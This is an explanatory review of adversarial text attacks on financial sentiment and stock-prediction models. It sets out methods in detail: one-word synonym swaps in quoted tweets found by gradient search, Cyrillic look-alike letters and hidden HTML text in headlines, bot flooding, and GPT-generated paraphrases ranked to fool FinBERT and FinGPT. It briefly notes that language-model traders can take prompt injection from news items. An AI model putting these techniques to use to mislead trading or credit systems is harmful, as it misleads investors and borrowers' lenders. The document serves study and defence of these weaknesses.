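# Adversarial text attacks on financial sentiment and stock-prediction models

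## How trading systems read text and how a small edit can mislead them

Algorithmic trading systems are programs that decide when to buy and sell shares without a person approving each trade. Many use past prices, and some also use text such as news headlines, social media posts and company reports. A model turns the text into a number that represents good or bad news, and the system uses that number in its trading decisions. Adversarial text is written or altered to make such a model give the wrong output. The change may be as small as swapping one word for a synonym, or one letter for another that looks the same but has a different computer code, and a human reader may never notice it.

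Firms keep their trading systems secret, so it is hard to establish how many trade this way. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) surveyed 27 practitioners, most of them at asset managers and hedge funds. About 70% said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. This figure is only a rough indication, because the researchers chose the 83 people they invited.

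### One headline, from feed to order

Rizvani and colleagues built a complete trading system for their experiments from parts described in earlier research. One of their headlines, "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion", makes the system's steps easy to follow.

The system first collects the headline. The researchers took theirs from Refinitiv, a financial news vendor, though a program could copy the same words from a public news site. Next, a language model matches the headline to a company. A search of Refinitiv for Microsoft returned this same Nvidia headline because the article underneath mentions Microsoft, whose shares had fallen by 1%. Without the matching step, the system would have treated good news about Nvidia as good news about Microsoft.

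A model then scores the headline between −1 (very bad news) and 1 (very good news). The system averages all of a company's scores for the day, and then averages the last seven daily figures to steady the signal. Meanwhile a separate neural network takes the past 50 days of prices and trading volumes and forecasts tomorrow's price, which the system expresses as a proportional change. The two strands meet in a weighted sum:

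signal = w × forecast price change + (1 − w) × seven-day sentiment

The researchers tuned the weight w on past data. The system buys if the signal rises above a set threshold, sells short (bets that the price will drop) if it falls below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. The order goes through when the market opens the next morning.

Adding headlines to this system's price forecast raised its return from 7.9% to 19.22% in a backtest (a replay of the strategy on historical prices) of ten large American stocks over 14 months. The result covers only one system and one period, but it shows why a corrupted headline could be expensive.

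The writer can alter text at the source, or an intruder can alter it between the publisher and the trading system. Rizvani and colleagues also consider tampering at the news vendor, which they think very unlikely. Altered text can do harm at the matching step, where a headline is dropped if the model cannot link it to a company, or at the scoring step, where good news may be scored as bad. The price forecast takes in no text, so an edit cannot affect it directly.

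The effect of an attack also depends on whether the attacker changes a text that was already going into the system (a replacement attack) or adds a new one (an addition attack). On social media, addition is usually the only option, because attackers can't edit a stranger's post but can quote it, as one well-known experiment did with a tweet. Addition is weaker because the system averages the scores. If a company has a single headline on a quiet day and an edit changes its score from 0.5 to −0.9, the day's figure falls by 1.4, and the seven-day average is 0.2 lower for a week. If the attacker instead adds a second headline with a score of −0.9, the day's figure falls only to −0.2, half as far. Companies with little coverage are the easiest to move in a system of this design, because each headline has more weight in the day's average. If nine genuine headlines at 0.5 had appeared that day,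 the extra one would lower the mean only to 0.36.

### Four kinds of reader

The oldest way to score financial text is to count words from a list. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) compiled 2,337 words that usually mean bad news in finance, such as "loss", "litigation" and "misstatement". Researchers had previously used a general list from Harvard, but in 50,115 annual reports of American companies, nearly three-quarters of the "negative" words it picked up were words like "tax", "cost" and "liability", which merely describe the business. A text's score is the share of its words that appear on the Loughran-McDonald list, which averaged 1.39% in the annual reports. The University of Notre Dame maintains a version of the list, the *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024), which is free for academic research and available to firms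 under licence.

A word list can misjudge even text that nobody has altered. "Profit" and "fell" are each neutral on their own, but "profit fell" is bad news and "losses fell" is good news. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, dealt with this by marking whether a rise in each financial term is good (profit) or bad (liabilities), then looking for the direction in the rest of the sentence.

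Tweet-based neural predictors forecast prices directly from posts, without a sentiment score. The standard example is StockNet, which Xu and Cohen introduced in 2018 in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices*. It gathers tweets that contain a company's ticker symbol and represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. A neural network combines the words on either side of the ticker into one embedding per tweet. StockNet then weights the day's tweets, combines them with recent prices and estimates the probability that the share will rise or fall. Xu and Cohen built their dataset from two years of price movements in 88 stocks, leaving out the 38.72% of cases in which the price hardly moved. The network learns only from those movements, with no human labels for good and bad news, and the link between tweets and prices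 is weak. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the best accuracy for predictions from one day to the next is only about 60%.

Fine-tuned classifiers start from a model already trained on general English. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) took BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words in books and Wikipedia, and continued its training on 46,143 financial articles from Reuters. Araci then trained it on sentences that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. The model condenses a sentence into one list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into one of the three labels. Rodriguez Inserte, Nakhlé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis* that several later models share the name FinBERT. The FinBERT in Rizvani and colleagues' trading system is a 2023 model, not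 Araci's.

The labelled sentences came from the Financial PhraseBank, the usual benchmark in this field, which Malo and colleagues assembled. It holds 4,845 sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki. Three researchers and thirteen master's students at a business school judged whether each sentence was likely to have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price. They were told to use only what the sentence stated. Each sentence received between five and eight judgements. About 59% of the sentences were labelled neutral, 28% positive and 12% negative.

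The annotators' level of agreement matters for all later tests that used these sentences. On a sample that all sixteen had labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when choosing between positive and negative, but only 75.2% of the time between positive and neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the difficulty of telling real good news from what they call "company glitter".

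FinBERT matched the majority label on 86% of the sentences, and on 97% of those on which every annotator had agreed. But even without an attack, a finance classifier can get the sentiment of a plain sentence backwards. One sentence reported a pre-tax loss of €0.3 million, compared with €2.2 million in an earlier quarter. The annotators labelled it positive because the loss had shrunk, but FinBERT labelled it negative. Araci found that the most common type of failure was this inability to work out which figure is larger.

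General language models, the newest kind of reader, take their task from a written instruction. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) gave ChatGPT news from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether it meant the market was "going up" or "going down". The answer served as the signal, and it still predicted returns when the choices were "positive" and "negative" instead. Developers can also tune such a model for finance, as Rodriguez Inserte and colleagues did with thousands of examples, each containing an instruction, an input and the right answer. The same model can serve as a language-model analyst, which returns a judgement or a summary, or as a language-model trader, which outputs a decision to buy, sell or hold. Unlike a word list, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The operator's instruction and the news item both reach the model as text, so a news item can carry instructions of its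 own.

Rodriguez Inserte and colleagues found that the word-list approach scored lowest of all the methods they compared on the PhraseBank. That ranking reflects accuracy on unaltered sentences, which doesn't show how a model will behave on sentences someone has tampered with.

### What an attack is, and how researchers count successes

Most of the experiments in this field rely on a meaning-preserving edit, a change after which a competent human reader would draw the same conclusion as before. The model that the experiment tries to mislead is the victim model. With a word list as the victim, the whole thing fits on two lines:

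- "The company made a loss, and sales declined."
- "Revenue was lower than costs, and sales decreased."

Both sentences have eight words and give an investor the same bad news, but the program scores the first as very negative and the second as not negative at all. In the first, "loss" and "declined" are on Loughran and McDonald's negative list, so the negative share is two in eight, or 25%. The second has no words on the list, so its share is zero. "Costs", "lower" and "decreased" are all on the old Harvard list, but Loughran and McDonald left them out because they are so often harmless.

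Loughran and McDonald decided against letting the data pick a short list of the words that moved share prices most, because managers who knew of such a list would systematically avoid those words. A long list makes avoidance harder, though not in a headline, where one or two words determine the entire score. In an annual report of 10,000 words, about 139 would typically be on their list, and a company would have to replace some 55 of them to move its score by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much reports differ. Loughran and McDonald also tested a version of the score that gives less weight to words found in most reports. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of them, so a company would gain almost nothing under that version by removing it. Rewording can also be automated, and researchers have used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite negative sentences.

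Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate. Xie and colleagues define it as the percentage of attempts that change the model's output, and they attack only cases the model had got right. If a predictor is right on 600 days out of 1,000 and an attack flips 60 of those predictions, the success rate is 10%, but only 6% of all predictions have changed. When Rizvani and colleagues compared language models on altered headlines, they counted only full reversals between positive and negative, so a change from positive to neutral did not count. Success rates from two papers can therefore seldom be compared without checking what each paper counted.

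Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, the attacker has the victim model's internal weights and can calculate which word change would shift the output most. The published word list is an extreme case, since anyone can download the entire "model" and check a sentence against it before release. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the weights. Rizvani and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only the name of one share the system trades and that the system scores headlines. A black-box attacker can try general tricks, or write a text to fool another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim.

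### Misread or deceived

A model has misread a text if an edit flips the model's output without changing the text's meaning. When the edit introduces a false claim and the model acts on it, the attacker has deceived the model much as he might have deceived a person.

Rizvani and colleagues swapped a few Latin letters in company names for Cyrillic letters of the same shape. A person sees the same name, but the model that matches headlines to companies often failed to recognise it. When that happened, the news did not affect the company's score.

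On 23 April 2013, a hacker took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The false report erased $136 billion of market value in 60 seconds, according to a figure cited by Xie and colleagues. A program that scored the tweet as terrible news would have been deceived, but it would not have misread the text. Xie and colleagues do not count the episode as an adversarial attack, which makes sense because they study altered words. It does fall under the broader definition, which also includes text written from scratch to mislead.

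The two failures need different remedies. A model that reads text more accurately, or a filter that converts odd characters back to ordinary ones, can reduce misreading, but neither does much against well-written false news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of fabricated news given to a language-model trader, concludes that no filter that checks only content can separate the fakes from real news, because both have the same marks of credibility. It recommends verifying where an item came from and limiting the size of the trade it can trigger.

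Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Rizvani and colleagues also hid a phrase about losses and layoffs in a headline's web code, where a browser does not display it. The model scored this false statement accurately, which sounds like deception, but it misread the page as a human reader would see it. Rewordings are hard to classify for a different reason, because somebody has to decide whether the meaning stayed the same. The PhraseBank annotators almost never confused positive with negative, so a model that switches from one to the other after a light rewording has very probably misread the text. A switch from positive to neutral is much weaker evidence, since people with the same training often disagree about that boundary.

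## Changing one word in a quoted tweet

In July 2022, Yong Xie and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind on stock predictors at a computational linguistics conference in Seattle. As far as they knew, nobody had studied adversarial attacks on financial text models before. According to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, the idea came from Xie, then a doctoral student, who had learned during an internship at a Chinese trading firm that investors commonly used such models.

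The predictors attacked in the 2022 experiment are old by now. The model in *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) does better than StockNet on StockNet's own dataset. *Predicting Stock Price Movement with LLM-Enhanced Tweet Emotion Analysis* (2025) describes a predictor that first filters tweets with Llama, a large language model. By October 2026, the targets in *Fake News, Real Crashes* were language-model traders. The 2022 experiment is still useful because it adds only one tweet, which differs from a genuine one by a single word.

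### Why the attacker adds a tweet

Twitter users can't edit one another's posts, so Xie and colleagues used an addition attack. The attacker posts a near-copy of a genuine tweet as a quote tweet, and the predictor receives both as input.

The main example is a tweet about the mining company BHP, which had announced that it would split off its non-core assets, with "details expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attacker quotes the tweet but replaces "filled" with "exercised". StockNet predicted that BHP's shares would rise when its input was only the genuine tweets, but that they would fall when the altered quote was added.

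A near-copy is more likely than a tweet written from scratch to pass the filter that selects relevant tweets, because it contains the company's ticker symbol and resembles a post that the predictor has already accepted. It also makes no false claim, so Twitter's moderators have little reason to remove it. The attacker can't change the prices, which come from public records, or the tweets from earlier days.

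### Choosing the tweet, the word and the synonym

A stock predictor of this type can be written as a function:

ŷ = f(c, p)

Here c is the collection of tweets about a share over the last few days, p is the price data for those days, f is the predictor, and ŷ is its forecast for the next day, either 1 (up) or −1 (down). The attacker has three choices to make, and Xie and colleagues write each one as a list of zeros and ones:

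- m has an entry for each of today's tweets, with a 1 for a tweet to quote.
- z has an entry for each word in each tweet, with a 1 for a word to change.
- u has an entry for each possible substitute, with a 1 for the one to use.

The altered tweets, c′, are then

c′ = (1 − m·z)·c + m·z·u·S(c)

where S(c) is the list of available synonyms for every word. In the BHP tweet, m is 1 for the tweet and z is 1 for "filled". The first term is therefore zero at that position, and the second term inserts the synonym for which u is 1, "exercised". At every other position m·z is zero, so the original word stays.

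Two budgets keep the attack small. The attacker may quote at most b_s tweets and change at most b_w words in each, and every changed word gets exactly one substitute. Both budgets were 1 in the main experiment. Within these limits, the attacker looks for the m, z and u that minimise

L(c′ ∪ c, p, f)

The symbol ∪ means the predictor receives both the altered and the genuine tweets. L is the attack loss, which gets smaller as the predictor moves away from its original, correct forecast. Xie and colleagues based it on cross-entropy, a standard measure of how little probability a model gives to the right answer.

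The synonyms come from GloVe, a published set of word embeddings, and each word's possible substitutes are its nearest neighbours there. GloVe learns from which words occur together, so neighbours are words that people use in similar contexts, and some of the swaps replace a word with one that means something different.

With a budget of one tweet and one word, the search is small. If a share has three tweets of ten words each, and every word has five synonyms, there are 3 × 10 × 5 = 150 possible quotes. If the attacker quotes two tweets and changes two words in each, the number rises to about 3.8 million, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical.

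Xie and colleagues instead used the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each input. A yes-or-no choice can't change slightly, so they used a technique called relaxation, letting the entries of m, z and u take any value between 0 and 1 during the search.

For synonyms, the search gives each candidate a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

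weight of synonym k = exp(u_k) / sum of exp(u) over all the synonyms

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three synonyms give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predictor receives the weighted average of their embeddings, which does not correspond to a real word. The search adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, then puts the synonym with the largest weight into the tweet.

Mixing doesn't work for choosing the word or the tweet, because combining all the words in a tweet produces a single imaginary word and loses the sentence. Xie and colleagues wrote two programs, or solvers, that deal with this differently.

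The joint solver adjusts all three choices at once. It uses projected gradient descent, which moves m and z a little in the direction the gradient indicates, then returns them to the nearest values the budgets allow. During the search, the solver quotes every tweet from that day so that it has a gradient for each one. At the end, it keeps only the tweets with the highest values. An extra term in the loss favours a few large values over many small ones, though the results were similar without it. The search settled after about four rounds on all three victim models.

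The alternating greedy solver first looks for the tweet and word that would increase the predictor's error most if changed. It then uses the mixing method to find a synonym, and repeats both steps.

### The three victims and their data

StockNet, the first model attacked, bases each forecast on a five-day window, with at most 40 tweets per day and 30 words or symbols per tweet. Xu and Cohen counted a day as "up" if the share gained more than 0.55% and "down" if it lost at least 0.5%, which gave them 26,614 cases split almost evenly between the two. StockNet predicted 58.23% of its test cases correctly, against 50.89% for random guessing. A version that used only tweets was equally accurate, while one that used only prices was correct 54.96% of the time. StockNet's small advantage over guessing therefore comes mostly from tweets, which an attacker can influence.

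The other two models attacked, FinGRU and FinLSTM, are named after GRU and LSTM, two common types of neural network that process a sequence step by step and keep a running memory. StockNet has a more elaborate second stage, which estimates hidden factors behind each day's price movement. But all three models use the same first stage to turn tweets and prices into numbers, and the changed word enters through that stage. Similar results on the three are therefore weaker evidence of a general flaw than similar results on three unrelated designs would be.

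The attack data are 10,824 cases from Xu and Cohen's dataset, covering 88 stocks between 2014 and 2016, with 9,416 cases for training and 1,408 for testing. Xie and colleagues trained FinGRU and FinLSTM for 100 rounds and kept the version of each that did best on the test cases. This makes the two models look more accurate than they would be on new data.

Tweets are also scarce in this dataset. *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023) lists 106,271 tweets for 87 stocks over 696 days, or fewer than two per stock per day on average, and Xie and colleagues used only 57,533. One more tweet can easily be a third or half of what the model receives about a company that day. Popular stocks get far more tweets. The data in *Predicting Stock Price Movement with LLM-Enhanced Tweet Emotion Analysis* include 37,173 tweets about Tesla from one year, about 100 a day, and the Llama filter removed roughly half of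 them. An attacker's quote would have to pass that filter, and the model would then receive it along with about 50 other tweets.

### How often the forecast changed

The table gives the success rates of attacks that use one tweet and change one word, as a share of the forecasts that had been correct. For comparison, Xie and colleagues also added tweets with a random edit.

| Victim | Edit | Random | Joint solver | Alternating greedy solver |
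|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | word swapped | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | word swapped | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | word swapped | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| StockNet | word deleted | 3.6% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| FinGRU | word deleted | 4.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| FinLSTM | word deleted | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

A carefully chosen swap was more than three times as effective as a random one against StockNet and FinGRU. The highest success rate in the table, 19.7%, was against FinLSTM, but the careful choice mattered least there because a random swap already overturned 11.9% of the model's correct forecasts. Many of those forecasts were probably close to 50–50, so almost any extra tweet could tip them.

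The best of these predictors are right about 60% of the time. If an attack overturns 16.8% of such a model's correct forecasts, its accuracy falls to 60 × (1 − 0.168), or about 50%, no better than a coin toss. Random edits at StockNet's rate of 4.5% would only reduce it to about 57%.

This calculation overstates the damage, because an attacker can't know beforehand which forecasts will turn out to be correct. There are only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong forecast makes it right. If the attacker targeted every forecast and succeeded equally often with right and wrong ones, 10 of the 60 correct forecasts in every 100 would become wrong, but nearly 7 of the 40 wrong ones would become right. Accuracy would then fall to about 57%, not 50%. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to make a competitor's model useless, but not for one who wants to push a particular share's forecast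 up or down.

Deleting a word was less effective than swapping one, by about five percentage points with the joint solver and four with the greedy solver. On FinLSTM, deletions chosen by the solvers did about as well as random ones. If the model was right on 60% of the 1,408 test cases, the joint solver's advantage over random deletion was about two forecasts.

Attacks on StockNet succeeded more often as the attacker quoted more tweets and changed more words, but the gains soon levelled off. Xie and colleagues concluded that changing one word in one tweet was the most efficient attack.

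When Xie and colleagues replaced the genuine tweet with a copy that had one word changed, the attack succeeded against StockNet far more often than when they added the altered copy alongside the original. The success rate was close to that of the best attacks on other kinds of text model. In an addition attack, the genuine tweet still influences the prediction, so the low success rates in the table don't show that the models handle odd wording well. A news vendor or an intruder who could alter text before it reached the system would succeed considerably more often than a Twitter user.

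It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the changed word. Even an exact copy of a pessimistic tweet would give pessimism more weight in the day's average, and the solvers can pick whichever tweet does the most damage. The random edits can't separate the effect of the word from that of the tweet, because their tweets were not chosen for effect. A fair test would quote the solver's chosen tweet unchanged, but Xie and colleagues don't report one. The choice of tweet may matter, since just deleting a word from a well-chosen tweet overturned 10% to 12% of correct forecasts.

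### What the attacker needs to know

The experiment was a white-box attack, in which both solvers calculate gradients from the victim model's weights. They also need the day's other tweets and the prices, because the best word to change depends on the model's other inputs. Tweets that arrive after the attacker has posted could therefore undo the effect. The experiment doesn't support the claim that Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, made to IBM Research that to manipulate stock prices "you don't need access to an investor's model or data".

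An attacker who could query the model but didn't have its weights could try all 150 or so possible quotes in the earlier example. A trading firm would be unlikely to let outsiders query its model, however. The remaining option is to design the edit on a substitute model and use it against the real one, which Xie and colleagues did not test. Of the attacks they did test, the random edits are the closest to an outsider's attack, because they require no knowledge of the model. They overturned about one correct forecast in 20 for StockNet and FinGRU, and almost one in eight for FinLSTM.

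The published success rates may understate how often a single swap can work. The joint solver's rate was five points higher than the greedy solver's on StockNet but about three points lower on FinLSTM, although both searched for the best single swap. Each solver must therefore have missed swaps that would have worked. There are so few candidates that an attacker who had the model could try them all and would succeed at least as often as the better solver.

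It is also unclear who would gain from the attack. In *Research shows modified retweets could fool stock trader algorithms*, a University of Illinois article (Laws, 2022), Xie pointed out that attackers can't see the results of their attack. Wang thought an investment firm was a more likely attacker, since it could switch off its own model for ten to thirty minutes, mislead its competitors' models with altered retweets, and profit from their mistakes. That would require victims that trade within minutes, whereas the three models in the experiment forecast one day ahead. Wang also told Laws that the attack was "not manipulating the stock price", only the predictions, which contradicts the title of IBM's article. Xie and colleagues also measured the effect on a simulated portfolio, but this is a loss for whoever follows the model, and the share price in the simulation never responds.

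The researchers acknowledged to IBM Research that traders probably don't use these academic models directly, but argued that commercial models are similar enough to have the same flaws. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but it is still unconfirmed because they didn't attack any commercial models.

### Synonyms that change the sense

The attack is supposed to preserve each tweet's meaning, and Xie and colleagues expected the altered tweets to fool human readers as well as filters. They published ten altered tweets, each of which changed a forecast from "up" to "down". The edit to the BHP tweet leaves the facts unchanged, and most people would take "exercised in" for a slip. Another edit changes "latest information" to "latest discovery", which is also harmless.

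Other swaps change the meaning more. In one tweet, the attack changed "Top Buy Stocks" to "Top unsettled Stocks", which removes the recommendation to buy. An investor could reasonably be less optimistic after reading the altered version, so the model's response wasn't necessarily an error. Elsewhere "breakout", which traders use for a price that has moved beyond its usual range, becomes "appealing", and "at moment" becomes "at playday", which is nonsense. Closeness in GloVe evidently doesn't guarantee that a substitute keeps the meaning, or even that the sentence makes sense. Some of the successful attacks in the table may therefore be reasonable reactions to a changed message, though ten published examples are too few to estimate how many.

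Eight of the ten original tweets are lists of ticker symbols or advertisements for stock tips that name several companies and give almost no information about any of them. Only the BHP tweet and one about the Chinese company Alibaba discuss a single business. A competent human analyst would ignore the other eight, however they were worded. Yet replacing one word in such a tweet could reverse a forecast, which suggests that the predictors had learned loose associations between phrases and price movements. Such associations can be useful on average, but they don't teach a model to treat "information" and "discovery" alike.

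### Many posts in place of one word

An attacker can also add many posts instead of changing the wording of existing ones. Tetik (2026), in *When bots mislead markets*, simulated this with 1,091 financial tweets and posts of the kind that bots (automated accounts) could produce with a large language model. The sentiment classifiers were trained only on genuine tweets, then scored streams in which up to 70% of the posts came from bots. There were four types of bot: one paraphrased what people had written, one posted only positive messages, one posted only negative messages, and one had the wrong sentiment label on a tenth of its posts. Each type was tested ten times at each of eight levels of contamination, for a total of 320 tests.

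Negative bots caused what Tetik calls critical distortion once they made up 20% of the stream, while positive bots had to reach 40% to have the same effect. Tetik connects this to negativity bias, the tendency of investors and sentiment models to give bad news more weight than good.

The study's code, *LLM Bot Contamination Risk in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, allows a simpler explanation: the positive share of a mostly positive stream has more room to fall than to rise. The code counts a change of more than ten percentage points in the share of positive posts as distortion, and it calculates that share from the posts' labels, before any model has scored them. Suppose 70% of the genuine posts are positive. If negative bots replace a fifth of the stream, the positive share falls to 56%, a change of 14 points. If positive bots replace a fifth, it rises only to 76%. At 30% positive bots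 the change is nine points, and at 40% it is 12.

Because the simulation increases contamination in steps of ten points, any stream that starts between about 67% and 75% positive will give thresholds of 20% and 40%. A half-positive stream would give the same threshold in both directions, and positive bots would be more effective in a mostly negative stream. If the published thresholds come from this calculation, they reflect the tweets used in the simulation and are not evidence of negativity bias. Firms shouldn't use them as general safety limits.

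Tetik's other main finding is better supported. The classifiers' F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable even as their estimate of public opinion drifted away from the truth. This is because the code scores the classifiers on the contaminated stream, where labelling a bot's negative post as negative counts as correct. The classifiers labelled the posts accurately, but the posts no longer represented what people thought. A firm that checks only how well its model labels individual posts would miss this drift.

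Both classifiers were simple. One was a statistical model based on word counts, and the other was VADER, which scores text using a word list. Language models were used only to write the bots' posts. A more accurate classifier would hardly help here, because the total would be wrong even if every post were labelled correctly.

This attack requires no knowledge of the victim model and no clever wording, but it takes more posts than the quoted-tweet attack. For a stock with four genuine tweets a day, one extra tweet makes up 20% of the stream. For Tesla, with about 100 a day, an attacker would need 25 to reach the same proportion. Wang spoke to IBM Research of creating "a few hundred fake Twitter accounts", which is closer to Tetik's scenario than to the experiment with one changed word.

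Bots post about shares in large numbers. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* (2026) examined tweets about American companies from 2019 to 2022 and found that bots concentrated on shares that were doing badly, especially after losses and on days of heavy selling. If their posts are mostly negative, a sentiment average would be least reliable when a share is already falling, but the amount of activity doesn't establish the tone. Chen's University of Maryland dissertation, *Machine Tweeting* (2026), found that when bots spread companies' tweets about their earnings, share prices rose briefly and then fell back. Chen attributes this to bots amplifying an overreaction to the companies' own optimistic wording.

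## Rewording a financial sentence to change its sentiment score

The 2022 attack on stock predictors swapped single words, and the results sometimes made no sense. A large language model can rewrite the whole sentence in fluent English that an editor or a spam filter is unlikely to flag. This method suits attackers who write their own text and don't have to quote someone else's tweet.

### Getting past a word list

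In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) attacked keyword methods by using GPT-3 to rewrite sentences that the Financial PhraseBank's annotators had labelled negative. Finance researchers still use word lists widely because anyone can see which words produced a score, and Leippold was concerned that companies were already adapting their disclosures to machine readers. The 2023 working-paper version gives a success rate close to 99%. The PhraseBank has about 600 negative sentences, so at that rate the attack would fail on only about six.

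Word lists are easy to fool, because removing the listed words from a sentence is enough to avoid being scored on them. The 99% figure is therefore better evidence that word lists are weak than that GPT-3 is skilled.

Models such as BERT, which take the surrounding words into account, remained robust. But a sentence that avoids the words on a list isn't necessarily hard for BERT to classify, so a proper test requires searching for sentences that BERT misclassifies.

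### Searching for a paraphrase that the classifier misreads

Can Türetken (2024) developed such a search in a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. Leippold and Turetken (2024) turned this work into a working paper, *Battle of Transformers*, which the *Journal of Banking & Finance* published in 2026. The attack targeted FinBERT and FinGPT, a language model tuned for several financial tasks. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote the paraphrases.

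The steps are as follows, according to tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a review of the journal version:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, keeping its meaning and facts.
2. The program measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once according to GPT-4o and once according to the victim.
3. It ranks the paraphrases by the ratio of the two figures.
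4. GPT-4o checks that a high-ranking paraphrase has kept the original sentiment. The program tries only the top three, because further attempts add almost nothing.

Similarity here means closeness between embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths. Two lists that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones are close to 0. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. FinBERT's embeddings are compared the same way but have 768 entries.

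The ranking then uses this ratio:

score = similarity according to GPT-4o / similarity according to the victim

Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity to the original sentence of 0.95 under GPT-4o and 0.90 under the victim model, and another has 0.93 and 0.60. Dividing the first number by the second gives scores of 1.06 and 1.55. The second paraphrase ranks higher because it is almost the same as the original by GPT-4o's measure but quite different by the victim's. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the attacker doesn't need annotated sentences.

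But a high ratio doesn't guarantee a good paraphrase. Similarities of 0.70 and 0.40 would give a score of 1.75 and beat both the others, even though GPT-4o's figure suggests the sentence has drifted from the original. The check in the last step has to catch such cases.

Leippold and Turetken call this a white-box attack, whereas tommijohnsen calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. White-box is the better term, because the attack uses embeddings from inside the target model. Anyone can download FinBERT and get its embeddings. An attacker couldn't download a trading firm's private classifier, and would have to find paraphrases that work on a public model and hope they also work on the private one.

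On the PhraseBank, the attack changed 30% of FinBERT's predictions and 22% of FinGPT's. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0%, and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%, so most of the changes turned right answers into wrong ones. The attack changed more of FinBERT's predictions on two datasets it wasn't trained on, with 54% changed on a set of financial tweets and 50% on SEntFiN, a set of financial news items. For FinGPT, the share changed on those two datasets was in the low forties percent.

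tommijohnsen concludes that benchmark scores measure how consistently a model handles one particular phrasing. There is something to this, because FinBERT learned from PhraseBank sentences and its 97.2% partly reflects familiarity. The same fact complicates the 26-point fall. In Araci's original tests, FinBERT reached 97% only on sentences where the annotators were unanimous. If the attacked sentences included disputed ones, FinBERT would have lost some of those points on any unfamiliar wording, even wording that nobody had chosen to mislead it.

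### A profit rise that became neutral

A very mild rewrite can change the sentiment label. In one example, the classifier correctly gave a positive label to the original sentence, "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million," but a neutral label to the paraphrase, "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million."

The paraphrase leaves out "10 percent", but a reader can calculate it by dividing 566 by 515, which gives 1.099. The direction is at least as clear, because both "increased" and "up" express it. An investor would draw the same conclusion from either sentence, so the edit preserves the meaning and the classifier scored the paraphrase incorrectly.

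Three types of wording caused most of the errors. The first compares figures without a word for the direction of change, as when "reached" replaces "rose to". The second describes a loss as falling. When "fell" replaced "narrowed" in a sentence about a net loss, FinBERT's label switched from positive to negative. The third uses an alarming word in a harmless sense. FinBERT labelled a sales forecast negative when the paraphrase said sales were expected "to fall between" two figures.

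tommijohnsen traces all three to one cause, which is that the models match surface words and don't work out the financial meaning. The falling-loss and "fall between" cases fit that explanation well. The profit example fits it less well, because the paraphrase still has two words for the direction and the classifier failed anyway. Earlier researchers already knew about the difficulties with figures and with losses. What the attack adds is an automatic way to find sentences that trigger these errors.

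The two models also failed in different ways. According to tommijohnsen, more than 20% of FinBERT's changes on the PhraseBank were switches from positive to negative. FinGPT's positive predictions on the tweets more often became neutral (about 35%) than negative (fewer than 11%). For a fund that bets on both rises and falls, a neutral score only cancels a trade, whereas a negative one reverses it. If positive counts as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, a switch from positive to negative moves the day's sentiment twice as far as a switch from positive to neutral.

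Can Türetken measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct label. The error was 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. On the −1 to 1 scale, an error of 0.67 could mean that two-thirds of the predictions were one step off or that one-third were completely reversed.

People whose own words are scored by a model are best placed to use such an attack. Outside the stock market, they include borrowers. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) studied peer-to-peer loans, where applicants write their own descriptions of why they want the money. They found that small, neutral changes to these descriptions could substantially alter the output of a model that predicts default.

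### Checking that the meaning survived

In Leippold and Turetken's procedure, GPT-4o both writes the paraphrases and checks whether they keep the sentiment. If it misinterprets a sentence while rewriting it, it could easily make the same mistake while checking. The check also covers only sentiment, so a paraphrase could lose a fact, as the profit example lost its percentage, and still pass.

Embedding similarity is not a reliable safeguard against changes in meaning, because it can be high for two sentences that contradict each other. Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022), in *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*, used a program to replace words in the PhraseBank with their opposites. In one sentence about a Finnish retailer, sales that had "decreased by 10%" became sales that "increase by 10%". The company, the subject and the figure stayed the same, but bad news for an investor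 became good news.

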